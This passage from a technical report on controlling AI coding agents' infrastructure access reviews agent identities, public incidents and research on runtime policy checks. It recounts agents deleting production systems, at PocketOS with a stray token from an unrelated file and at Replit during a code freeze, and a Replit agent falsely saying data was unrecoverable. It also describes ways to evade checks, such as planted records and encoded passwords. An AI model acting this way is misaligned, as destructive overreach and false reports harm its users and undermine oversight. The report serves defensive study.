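Most of these controls work better if each agent has its own identity. AWS's guidance on agent permissions places companies whose agents use shared keys at the lowest of its maturity levels. At the next level, each agent has a dedicated role. AWS's *Overview of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity* describes the company's service for managing agents' identities and their credentials for AWS and outside services.

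The Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) describes a feature AWS previewed in December 2026 that gives agents identities inside its main access system. The feature uses SPIFFE, the identity system that NIST recommends building on. AWS compares the environment a program is running in with a template and issues a credential if they match. A token lasts at most an hour, while a certificate lasts 12 hours by default, which an administrator can shorten to one. So far, the feature works with AWS's managed Kubernetes service, which runs containerized programs, and with two parts of its platform for hosting agents. It doesn't cover a coding agent on Maya's laptop, where administrator credentials are most likely to be left accessible.

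Microsoft and Google began offering agent identities in 2025. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in the directory that companies use for staff accounts. Google Cloud gives agents on its hosting platform identities based on SPIFFE. Both providers support organization-wide limits, but they combine policies differently from AWS, so a company can't use the boundary example on either one without changing it.

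AWS says it aims to give each agent "no more access than the person it's working for". This is a weaker limit than the intersection rule, which also limits access to the task's scope. KBY Technologies points out that an agent running under a broad role has all of that role's access, whatever its identity is called. Separate identities would put the right name in the provider's log, but the company would still have to leave the replica out of the agent's boundary to stop it.

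## What incidents and measurements show about agents with infrastructure access

An agent whose role permits deletion may eventually delete something, even if its task was something else. In three publicly reported cases, a coding agent deleted part of a live system. The useful facts about each case are the agent's task, the credential it used, what that credential allowed, which control was missing and what the company recovered.

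### Kiro and the AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS engineers had Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses itself, make changes to a system, and AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, went down in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), these people said Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

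Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed "misconfigured access controls" and denied that AI was the cause. It said a misconfigured role could have led to the same result with any developer tool or a manual change. It also called the event brief and denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI tools. Engadget quotes the company as saying the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro apparently worked with those permissions. Briefly's summary of the coverage, *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, adds that changes made with Kiro normally need sign-off from two people.

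The two accounts are compatible, since Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment and the engineer's role may have wrongly allowed it. But Amazon needs a better model or a person who approves each destructive action if the main problem was the agent's choice, and narrower roles for engineers and agents alike if it was the role. Narrower roles are the better protection, because a permissions boundary that excludes the deletion will stop it whatever the model chooses.

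Amazon's explanation is incomplete. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but wouldn't necessarily have done so. Companies often give experienced staff more access than a task needs because they trust them not to use all of it, and an agent that inherits the role gets the same access without having earned that trust.

Amazon responded by requiring peer review for production access. This will help most if the reviewer sees the action itself, because a colleague who approves an engineer's access for an afternoon hasn't approved everything an agent might do with it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also quotes Amazon as saying that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before any action. Amazon's statements don't make clear whether someone approved this deletion or had turned the requests off. If someone approved it,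 the incident suggests that a prompt to the person running the agent is a weak check.

### A domain token that could delete PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how the company lost its production database on 24 April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

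The agent looked for a token that would let it delete a volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for deleting volumes. The agent sent one request, and Railway deleted the volume that held the production database. No pull request was involved, so a merge gate could not have stopped the deletion.

Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the token and the request. The token had Railway's broadest scope, which covers everything in a customer's account. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be narrowed. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace or to one environment within a project, but admits that the easiest route through Railway's setup produced a token with too much access.

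Choosing a narrower token might not have been enough. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion, but PocketOS needed this one for its domains, which probably belonged to production. Workspace and project tokens limit where they can be used, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe any way to limit what they can do there. A production token made for domains might therefore still have been able to delete the database. This supports Crane's request for limits by operation, although Crane was wrong that no narrower tokens existed.

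The explicit safety rules Crane had put in the project's configuration didn't stop the agent either. When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule against destructive git commands. Git manages code revisions, so that rule didn't clearly cover deleting a volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* rightly advises caution about details from the chatbot. A model's later explanation isn't a record of what caused its action. The token and the request are much better evidence, and both companies agree on them.

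PocketOS eventually got its data back, although some later accounts describe it as lost. Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but the older interface the agent used deleted them immediately and made the backups appear unavailable. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

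Railway also had offsite copies that it keeps for disasters. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both confirmed the recovery to ABC News. Cooper said the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. By then PocketOS had been without its recent data for more than 30 hours, so most of the disruption came from the time it took to reach someone who knew about the copies and could restore them.

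Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through every route, and it delays deleting the backups too. This would have worked well for PocketOS, because Crane contacted Railway's executives within ten minutes of the deletion, but it won't help a company that takes three days to notice.

Abdelwahab also recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and writes that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". This claim is too strong, because an agent that can run shell commands can ignore the MCP server and use any token it finds on the computer, as this one did. The company also has to remove such tokens from places the agent can read.

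### Replit and the production database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software platform Replit deleted a database of business executives' contacts. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had spent nine days building a web app with the agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of public reports about agent failures, lists the case as a deletion during a code freeze, when Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything.

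*Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, which quotes an article in Fast Company, explains that Lemkin's app and database both ran inside Replit. The platform let an agent working in development reach production data, so the agent didn't need to find a stray token. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said such access "should never be possible". Replit started separating development and production databases automatically that weekend. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code.

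The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that this was wrong and that the rollback had worked. At both Replit and PocketOS, the data still existed while its owner believed it was gone. Before a company gives an agent access, it should learn from the provider how to restore its databases, and it shouldn't rely on what the agent reports after a deletion.

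A credential that could not delete production resources would have stopped all three deletions. Instructions or approval prompts existed in some form in each case but didn't stop the deletion, so a company needs something else between the agent and its production data. Instructions and prompts may still prevent other deletions, which wouldn't make the news.

### Why incident counts give no failure rate

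These cases show how an agent can cause harm but not how often it happens. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of failures and the total number of attempts, and public collections have neither. If a collection contains 188 failures and agents attempted 10 million comparable tasks in the same period, the rate would be about 1 in 53,000. With a billion attempts, it would be about 1 in 5.3 million. The true number of failures would also be higher than 188 by an unknown amount, because companies have little reason to publicize their mistakes.

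*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) identified 188 cases relevant to businesses in which an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker. The study comes from Cyera, which sells data-security products. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, research, the press and online forums. They used Claude to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including the 188.

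The collection is a useful source of examples, but its count is unreliable. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, 218 in total. They include robotaxis stopping in traffic, which has little to do with development agents. Some examples rest on one user's complaint on GitHub. Halamish and Tokarev also write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, a month after the founder and the provider had both said otherwise. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also lists "significant data loss". Incident collections often include the first reports but not the later corrections.

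Adding several collections together would make the incident count less reliable. PocketOS appears in Cyera's collection, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, so a combined total could count it three times. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) cites the AI Incident Database entry.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. This increase doesn't prove that agents are becoming more dangerous. Halamish and Tokarev note that companies were adopting coding agents quickly at the time, and more use can lead to more failures even if the failure rate is falling. Press attention also leads people to report failures that they would once have ignored.

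Severity figures have the same problem. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) examined 547 reported failures of coding agents, rated nearly 60% of them high or critical in severity, and found data loss in 31.1%. It concludes that agents "rarely fail safely", but the sample can't support this because people are much more likely to report a deleted database than a failed command that changed nothing. The share of all failures that are severe is probably much lower.

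### Rates from controlled tests

Tests can provide a rate because the researchers know how many times they ran the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a test with 6,560 runs, of which 66.22% completed the task but also triggered a warning sign for unsafe behavior. It says the result "is not a production incident rate". A company can't predict incidents by multiplying such a rate by its number of tasks, because its tasks may lead an agent into unsafe actions much more or less often than the test's do.

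Tests are more useful than incidents for comparing models. In realistic browsing and workplace tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as causing data loss or using excessive access. Newer models may therefore be safer in this respect, but they may still take such actions, so a company shouldn't leave a powerful production token where an agent can find it.

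### Pull requests that change code and infrastructure together

Records of ordinary work provide a third kind of evidence. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (October 2026), Soualhi and Suleiman examined 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars to find out what happens when an agent changes both a program and the files that test, build or deploy it.

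These mixed changes made up about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in both the AIDev and MOSAIC datasets. More than 70% of them altered the automated workflows that test and release code. Fewer than 10% included files that create cloud resources, such as Terraform files, or roughly 97 pull requests in AIDev and 8 in MOSAIC. The study therefore provides evidence mostly about changes to these workflows, and much less about databases and servers.

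Soualhi and Suleiman matched each mixed change with one that altered only application code. Both changes came from the same agent and the same part of a project, used a similar language, and included a similar number of application files. Matching on size matters because larger changes usually take longer to merge, whatever they contain. They found matches for 687 mixed changes in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC.

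In AIDev, the median mixed change took 16.60 hours to merge and the median code-only change took 3.47, a difference of 13.13 hours. But the median difference within the matched pairs was only 0.84 hours. The two figures can differ this much because some changes merge in minutes and others wait for days. It would be misleading to tell a team to expect a 13-hour delay for a typical change. MOSAIC found no significant delay.

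The results on review matter more for authorization. Soualhi and Suleiman counted a merge as silent if nobody other than the author had reviewed the change or commented on it, leaving out bots:

| Matched pull requests | Silent merges, code only | Silent merges, code and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev (687 pairs) | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC (80 pairs) | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC (79 pairs) | 21.5% | 19.0% |

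Silent merges were slightly less common in AIDev when changes touched infrastructure files. In MOSAIC they appeared to be more common, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. There is no clear evidence that touching infrastructure makes people skip a review. There is firmer evidence that it doesn't reliably make them add one, even though a faulty deployment file can do more damage than faulty code.

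Soualhi and Suleiman also report that, among authors with no formal role in the repository, agents had 63.7% lower odds of human review than people. The difference in probability is smaller, because people's pull requests were reviewed 82.7% of the time and agents' 63.6%, making agents' pull requests about 23% less likely to be reviewed. This comparison covers all kinds of pull request, including those that change no infrastructure.

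A change merged without comment may still have been reviewed. If its author lacked write access, someone else must have merged it or set up a rule to do so, and that person may have read it. An agent's account may also have no formal role in a project even when a maintainer gave it the task, in which case the maintainer would know much more about the change than about one from a stranger. Merge records, like the records at Bashi AI, show what accounts did but little about what people checked.

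The study's advice that repositories require a person's approval for any change to infrastructure folders, and switch off automatic merging there, is still sound. This is especially important for workflow files, because a pull request can alter the test that is supposed to check it. A passing result then provides no independent evidence that the change is safe. The study's results describe practice in mid-2025 and cover only changes that eventually merged. AIDev also lacked usable file records for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests.

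### Text-to-Terraform: valid files and secure files

Review would matter less if agents wrote safe infrastructure files. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested how safely seven models write these files, using 17 tasks involving AWS storage, encryption keys and networks. Each task had six prompt versions, with three levels of detail about security, each with and without an example. Each model answered every version five times, which produced 3,570 files.

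Terraform first checked whether each file was valid. Two scanners then examined the valid ones. Checkov looks for breaches of policies on matters such as encryption, access and logging, and a file passed only if it had none. Trivy looks for dangerous settings, and a file passed if it had none of medium severity or worse. The table gives the results for four of the models:

| Model | Valid files, all prompts | Passed Checkov, detailed security prompt | Passed Trivy, detailed security prompt |
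|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| WizardCoder-33B | 77.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The model identifier that Vargas and colleagues list for Claude Opus 4 belongs to Opus 4.5. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since, so the percentages are a poor guide to what agents write now. The gap between the first column and the others is more likely to last, because a file can be valid and still open a storage folder to the public.

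Whether the prompt mentioned security made a great difference. When it didn't, only 1 file in the comparison passed Checkov and 11 passed Trivy, across all seven models. Feedback from the scanners also helped. After GPT-5.4 revised its files using their findings, 61.4% of the valid revisions passed Trivy, compared with 17.7% of the original files. A team can easily build both the security request and the scanner feedback into an agent's work.

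The low Checkov scores are less serious than they look. The two most common failures under the detailed prompt were storage without event notifications and storage without a copy in a second region. Many test systems need neither, and a second copy of customer data could be a risk. Trivy's results better match what most people would call a secure file, but neither scanner can detect problems that appear only when the system runs.

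Neither scanner checks whether the agent was allowed to request the resource. In the slow-report case, the development agent could write a Terraform file for an encrypted, private and fully logged replica of the production database. The file might pass both scanners, and the company would still have a copy of its customers' data that nobody had authorized. Only a separate policy check on the plan would catch the unauthorized request.

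## Permissions that are harmless alone and harmful in combination

A policy check on a Terraform plan can catch an unauthorized replica because one request contains the whole forbidden action. Other unauthorized results come from several requests, each of which the company would normally allow.

### Three permitted steps and one unauthorized change

Suppose the database agent refuses to index the orders table during business hours. The development agent searches the knowledge base for how the company has added indexes before and finds an old runbook that contains the password for the production database's maintenance account. It sends the password and the runbook's command to a testing agent, which runs database commands for several teams. The testing agent logs in and starts building the index. The build blocks new entries in the table, so customers can't place orders until it finishes.

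| Step | Local check | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| The development agent reads the runbook | The search service compares the runbook's labels with the agent's query scope | The runbook is an ordinary engineering note |
| The development agent messages the testing agent | The testing agent's server checks who may send it work | The reports team's agents may use it |
| The testing agent builds the index | The database checks the password and the account's permissions | The maintenance account may alter tables |

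Nobody authorized this change. The record of how it happened is split between two agents and a database, unlike at PocketOS, where one agent found a stray token and used it, so its log contained the whole sequence of events.

Removing the password from the runbook would prevent this case, but it wouldn't prevent harmful combinations that involve no misplaced secret. For example, an agent that can read customers' names and open public pull requests could publish those names.

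*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) defines this kind of violation as a series of actions that each pass a local check but together break an organization's rule, and proves that no check limited to local information can reliably detect one. In the slow-report case, the database receives the same password and command whether the database team supplied them for planned maintenance or an agent found them in a runbook. A check with only that information must allow both or refuse both. The result limits detection more than prevention, since the database could stop the index by refusing all maintenance logins during business hours, though this would also block some urgent repairs.

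### A policy that takes the history into account

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define a policy as a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

The function takes the agent's identity (A), the list of steps it has completed (P), the action it proposes (s\*), and a record that the organization keeps across all its agents (Σ). It returns the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the identity and the type of action. The function must always give the same output for the same inputs so that an auditor can reproduce any decision.

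A rule against using stray passwords could return 1 if all four of these conditions hold, and 0 otherwise:

- s\* changes production using a credential c
- Σ shows that an agent read c in a document
- A's registration does not list c among its credentials
- P contains no human approval of this change

When the development agent asks to read the runbook, the rule returns 0 because reading doesn't change production. The policy engine, which applies the rule, detects the password in the result and stores a fingerprint of it in Σ. The rule also returns 0 for the message to the testing agent, although a stricter rule could forbid agents from passing on credentials. When the testing agent proposes to build the index, its own history contains only the message, but Σ also holds the fingerprint from the runbook read. The rule therefore returns 1, and the engine blocks the command before it reaches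 the database.

The last condition has to specify which change was approved. One of Kaptein and colleagues' sample rules requires only that some human approval appear earlier in the path, so Maya's approval of a test database could also allow a change to production.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the outputs of several policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64, and the engine may block an action that has a low score under every individual policy. Kaptein and Khan call the combined score the probability of at least one violation, which is correct only if the violations are independent. If all 20 policies depend on the same fact, the true probability could be as low as 0.05. For credentials, a yes-or-no rule is safer and easier to explain. Their paper contains no experiments, and they work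 at Kyvvu, the company whose policy engine it describes.

### Rules on order, origin and quantity

Rules that use history differ in what a checker must observe. The example origin rule below assumes the company has a vault, a service that stores credentials and issues them to approved agents.

| Rule | Example for the slow report | What the checker must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Event order | Build an index only after a person approves it | Approvals and changes, their order, and the table each concerns |
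| Origin of a value | Log in to production only with a credential the vault issued to this agent | Results of earlier calls, values in later calls, and values passed between agents |
| Shared budget | Copy at most 100,000 customer records for one ticket | Every copy by every agent working on the ticket |

In an example from *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, a coding agent is allowed to read secrets to configure software and to open pull requests in outside repositories. Together, these permissions let it publish a secret. The paper proposes that once the agent reads a secret, it should lose permission to publish outside the company for the rest of the session, while still being able to read code and run tests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly allows a database query and a GitHub update separately, but blocks the update if it follows the query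 and would send database records to GitHub.

The coding-agent rule is simple but imprecise, because it stops an agent that reads a test password in the morning from publishing an unrelated fix in the afternoon. It would also miss the slow-report case, where the password goes to another agent inside the company.

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for origin rules. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, they replayed recorded agent runs through a rule checker. Their general rules flagged risky actions, such as payments and deletions, that had no earlier approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted attacks, these rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. These figures are of little use for judging order rules, because AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals, so the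 rules flagged every risky action.

An origin rule for the banking tasks flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. Compared with the general rule, which flagged every payment, it reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. The sample had only 25 ordinary runs. In a larger set of 700, the origin rule cleared 75 runs that the general rule had flagged.

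An attacker could get around this rule by planting a line that looked like an account record. Such lines cleared 94% of the flagged runs. Kekatos and colleagues then trusted a recipient only if the name was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines worked after that, and detection stayed the same. In the slow-report case, the checker should likewise confirm with the vault that it issued the password and ignore any claims about the password in a document.

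*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines order and origin rules. Before a task starts, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, without reading anything the agent will retrieve later. For the slow report, the policy might let the agent examine the query any number of times and then request one index, on a column that the query uses. Sapien tracks the agent's progress and refuses any call that the policy doesn't allow at that point.

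Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, then checked whether the policy still allowed any series of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task. Toolathlon, the second benchmark, has longer tasks that use software such as GitHub.

| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien | Average task time with no policy | Average task time with Sapien |
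|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% | 12–62 seconds | 66–144 seconds |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% | 548 seconds | 679 seconds |

Sapien helped more on Toolathlon because the attacks there misused tools that the task needed, and a tool list has to allow those tools. Most of the remaining attacks depended on the meaning of a text, such as a false statement in a report. Most of the delay came from writing the policy, since a check by ordinary code took less than a millisecond.

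The policies reduced task completion only slightly. On AgentDojo, agents with a policy finished one to five fewer of the 97 tasks than agents without one. On Toolathlon, Sapien blocked about two calls per task, and agents recovered from 84% of these refusals within one retry. Refusals were rarer on AgentDojo but harder to recover from, and only 17 of the 54 led to a later permitted call.

These results are encouraging for agents with narrow tools but less so for development agents, because Sapien can't predict what a shell command will do. Tiffany and colleagues withheld a general Python tool from every agent in the Toolathlon tests. Sapien could also share CaMeL's weakness between agents if the testing agent's copy of Sapien treated the development agent's message as the user's request.

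Order and origin rules both miss harm that comes from quantity alone, as when ten helpers each spend a full AIP budget. If three agents working on one ticket each try to copy 40,000 customer records, a shared budget of 100,000 has to apply this test to each request:

records copied + records reserved + records requested ≤ 100,000

Agents work at the same time, so if two check the total before either finishes copying, both may pass when only one should. The budget service should therefore check the total and reserve the records in a single operation, then release the reservation if the copy fails. The third agent's request would fail because 80,000 + 40,000 exceeds the limit.

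*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that if one customer or account appears under several names, the total will be wrong and more logging won't fix it. Similarly, in the slow-report case, an agent that could open a second ticket would get a second budget, so agents shouldn't be able to create budgets for themselves.

Approval thresholds have the same weakness, because an agent can split one large refund into several small credits. The five-plane architecture avoids this by requiring approval for any action that pays out money, whichever tool the agent uses. A shared running total would also catch the split refund and would interrupt fewer small payments.

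### Where the check can sit

| Place | Information available | Main way around the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | One agent's plans, messages and tool calls | Code in the same process alters or skips it |
| A gateway between agents and tools | Calls from every agent that uses the gateway | A direct connection to the service |
| The operating environment | Files, programs and network connections | A harmful request over a permitted connection |
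| The service that owns the resource | Every change to the resource and the account behind it | A valid credential in the wrong hands |

Checks inside the agent's process are the easiest to adopt. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, for example, consists of software packages that developers can add to existing agents written in several programming languages. Its main policy engine runs in the agent's process and checks each tool call. A team can adopt such a toolkit without redesigning its network, and it can catch many honest mistakes.

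Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTKERNEL*, argue that this kind of check is too easy to bypass. Any code in the process could change the policy, skip the check or call a tool directly. A tool that passes the check could also start another program that does something else. The objection is strong if the agent can run code in that process, but weaker if the model can only choose from fixed tools, because its output can't rewrite the program. Development agents usually fall between these two cases. Their commands often run as separate programs, but those programs may be able to edit the policy file or use a credential stored on the same machine.

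Zou and colleagues propose AgentKernel, a system that routes all access to models, tools and storage through three adapters. Before a tool runs, AgentKernel works out which files and network addresses the tool may use. The operating system then enforces these limits on the tool and every program it starts. If the limits on the testing agent's tools excluded the production database's address, those tools could not connect to the database, even with the password from the runbook.

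The guarantee holds only if the agent has no route around the adapters, and Zou and colleagues leave each company to ensure that. They also write that AgentKernel could run as a library inside the agent's program without losing the guarantee, because the agent would have no other credentials or direct connections. If so, keeping credentials away from the agent seems to matter more than where the check runs, which weakens their case against in-process checks. They haven't yet measured how much delay AgentKernel adds or how well it resists attack under realistic workloads.

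A gateway is usually the best place to enforce rules that involve several agents, because it can hold their combined history and keep credentials out of their reach. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps this history in the enforcement layer rather than relying on what agents report about themselves. It records sensitive values from one agent's results and looks for them in other agents' later calls, so it could recognize the runbook's password when the testing agent tried to use it. This works only if the password passed through a monitored point, and an agent might defeat a simple match by encoding the password or splitting it in two.

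If a gateway fails, the company has to either stop its agents or let them work unchecked. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever regulations require the controls.

The agent can't avoid the database, since every change to the orders table happens there. But the database receives only the account and the command, so it can't check how the agent got the password. The two checks therefore work best together. The gateway can check the history and attach a signed approval to the request, and the database can reject any change to the table that lacks one. An agent that logged in directly with the stolen password then couldn't change the table.

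The five-plane architecture takes a similar approach on a larger scale. One component uses the full history to decide on each action, and the company's existing network, identity, device and data controls enforce the decision. This division is sensible because the existing controls don't have to track the whole task. In tests, the policy engine made each decision in less than ten microseconds, but the paper doesn't evaluate the full architecture with live agents.

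### Histories with missing parts

Even a well-placed check needs a complete history, and agents often hold different parts of it. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an order agent that sends European customers' data to a shipping agent, which forwards it to an analytics agent in the United States. Each handover passes its own check, but the full route breaks a rule about where the data may go. On 5,000 synthetic data flows, a system that tracked data across agents caught 98.3% of violations, while two systems that checked each handover separately caught 76.8% and 78.8%. The setup guaranteed part of this gap, because the separate checks lacked information that some of the rules required. Enforcement took 127 milliseconds, which is short compared with most model calls.

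*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested rules on five working agents that query a US government database of drug labels. The agents needed a supervisor's approval before each query. Enforcement reduced unauthorized queries from 40 in 15 trials to none, and the answers were just as accurate. Average running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds.

A history that spans two companies is harder to assemble. A supplier that runs the testing agent may refuse to share its logs, which could contain other customers' data. The two companies could instead exchange short labels, such as "this request includes a credential from a document", along with the delegation token. The receiving company would still have to trust the sender to label requests correctly. Kaptein and colleagues limit their framework to a single organization and leave this problem open. Even within one organization,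 Kyvvu's shared record can lag behind agents that act at nearly the same moment, so a check against a rule may miss a violation.

Agents also act outside the monitored route. If the development agent reads the runbook through an unmonitored command, the engine never stores the password's fingerprint, so the sample rule returns 0 and the index goes ahead. *LEANGUARD* (2026) refuses an action if it can't evaluate a condition, and a computer-checked proof shows that its checker applies the rules as defined. Refusing is a good default, but an unrecorded event may not cause the error that would trigger it.

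The rule is safer if it requires evidence that the password came from a proper source. Its second condition could become "Σ has no record that the vault issued c to A for this task". The engine would then refuse the runbook's password no matter how the agent obtained it. It would also refuse legitimate passwords that the vault doesn't manage, so the company would have to move those into the vault first.

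### Too many rules to maintain

If agents can perform 50 different operations, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of different operations and 117,600 sequences of three. Nobody can write and review a rule for each one. A company can instead write rules about broad classes, such as "credential" and "production change", and about the few results it most needs to prevent. A new tool then only has to be assigned to the right class, but if it is assigned to the wrong one, every rule that should cover it may fail to apply.

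*NOMOS* (2026) uses software to generate rules from a company's written policies, then checks each tool call against them. With one model, the measured attack success rate on the AgentDojo benchmark's banking tasks fell from 46.5% to zero. However, planted instructions still diverted payments to recipients the user already knew, which the benchmark did not count as successful attacks. In the travel tasks, an unauthorized calendar event got through because one generated rule was weaker than the policy it came from.

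Writing a rule twice can expose translation errors. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) compared a policy written for use inside the agent's program with a version for outside auditors, and the two agreed on all 720 test histories. Both versions could still omit something the company meant to forbid. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running a new rule without enforcement at first, to see which ordinary work it would have blocked. The test should also include known bad sequences, such as the runbook password reaching the testing agent, because a rule that never blocks anything would pass a test on ordinary work alone.

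## Granting extra permission during a task and withdrawing it

Rules that block harmful actions will sometimes block work the company wants done. In the slow-report case, the permissions boundary stops the development agent from copying the production database. But if the agent has timed its new query on artificial orders and the results don't match what customers experience, it may have a good reason to make the copy.

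The company could have given the agent a standing permission to copy production data. The agent would then hold that permission even when its current task didn't need it, and an injected instruction could make the agent use it during any ticket. Parkinson and colleagues describe the same dilemma with a GitHub token. An agent that summarizes one repository's issues needs two read-only tools. A common type of broad token gives it about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository its user can access. A narrow token would be safer, but it would prevent the agent from doing its next task, fixing a failing build.

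### One temporary grant, step by step

A temporary grant lets the company keep the agent's normal permissions narrow and add one permission when a task calls for it. For the replica, it could work like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refusal | The cloud provider refuses the replica, and the agent learns which permission is missing |
| Request | The agent submits a form with the ticket, the operation, the database, the time needed and the alternatives it tried |
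| Decision | A rule approves routine requests, such as a larger test database, and sends this one to a person |
| Credential | A separate service issues a credential for one replica of this database, valid for 30 minutes |
| Use | The enforcement point checks the request against the credential and marks the credential as used |
| Expiry | The credential stops working, and a cleanup service deletes the replica on the agreed date |
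| Record | The log links the request, the decision, the person who made it and the replica |

The service that issues the credential holds the wider role, so the agent's own boundary doesn't change. The agent's stated reason can help a person decide, but a rule shouldn't rely on it, because an injected instruction can supply a convincing reason.

### AGNTCY's task-based access control

AGNTCY offers part of this process under the name task-based access control. An administrator lists the tools each agent may call and marks some of them "Needs Approval". When an agent calls a marked tool, the service notifies a person's registered device and briefly holds the call while it waits for an answer. The service checks the rules at every call, so a rule change can take effect before a token expires.

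In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an agent to find out why checkout has slowed and fix it if that is safe. A specialist agent may read the logs but needs approval to restart the payments service. In the planned design, the engineer's approval would produce a credential that names the task, the specialist agent, the restart and that one service. The credential would expire when the task ends.

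AGNTCY had not built all of this by August 2026. Its rules apply to an agent and a tool whatever the task, so despite the name they are standing permissions with an approval step. It also lacked the proposed extension for naming operations in A2A messages, a link between the approval rule and A2A's paused state, and a format for the credential. AGNTCY's notification shows only the caller, the recipient and the tool, so a person who sees a request to use "create replica" can't tell which database the agent will copy.

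### Elastic Least Privilege

AGNTCY's rules give the same answer however much authority an agent already has. Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to make extra authority more expensive as an agent accumulates it. Each agent has a small baseline of free permissions. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may borrow, and the company's security team sets a ceiling, which forbids certain operations and combinations. An issuer outside the agent handles each request as follows:

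1. It refuses a request that goes beyond the envelope or breaks the ceiling.
2. It calculates what the agent's borrowed permissions would cost per minute.
3. It lends the permission for a limited time if the agent's budget could support that cost for a set period, and otherwise asks the owner.
4. It withdraws the permission when the loan ends, the agent returns it or the budget runs out.

The cost is:

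cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ)

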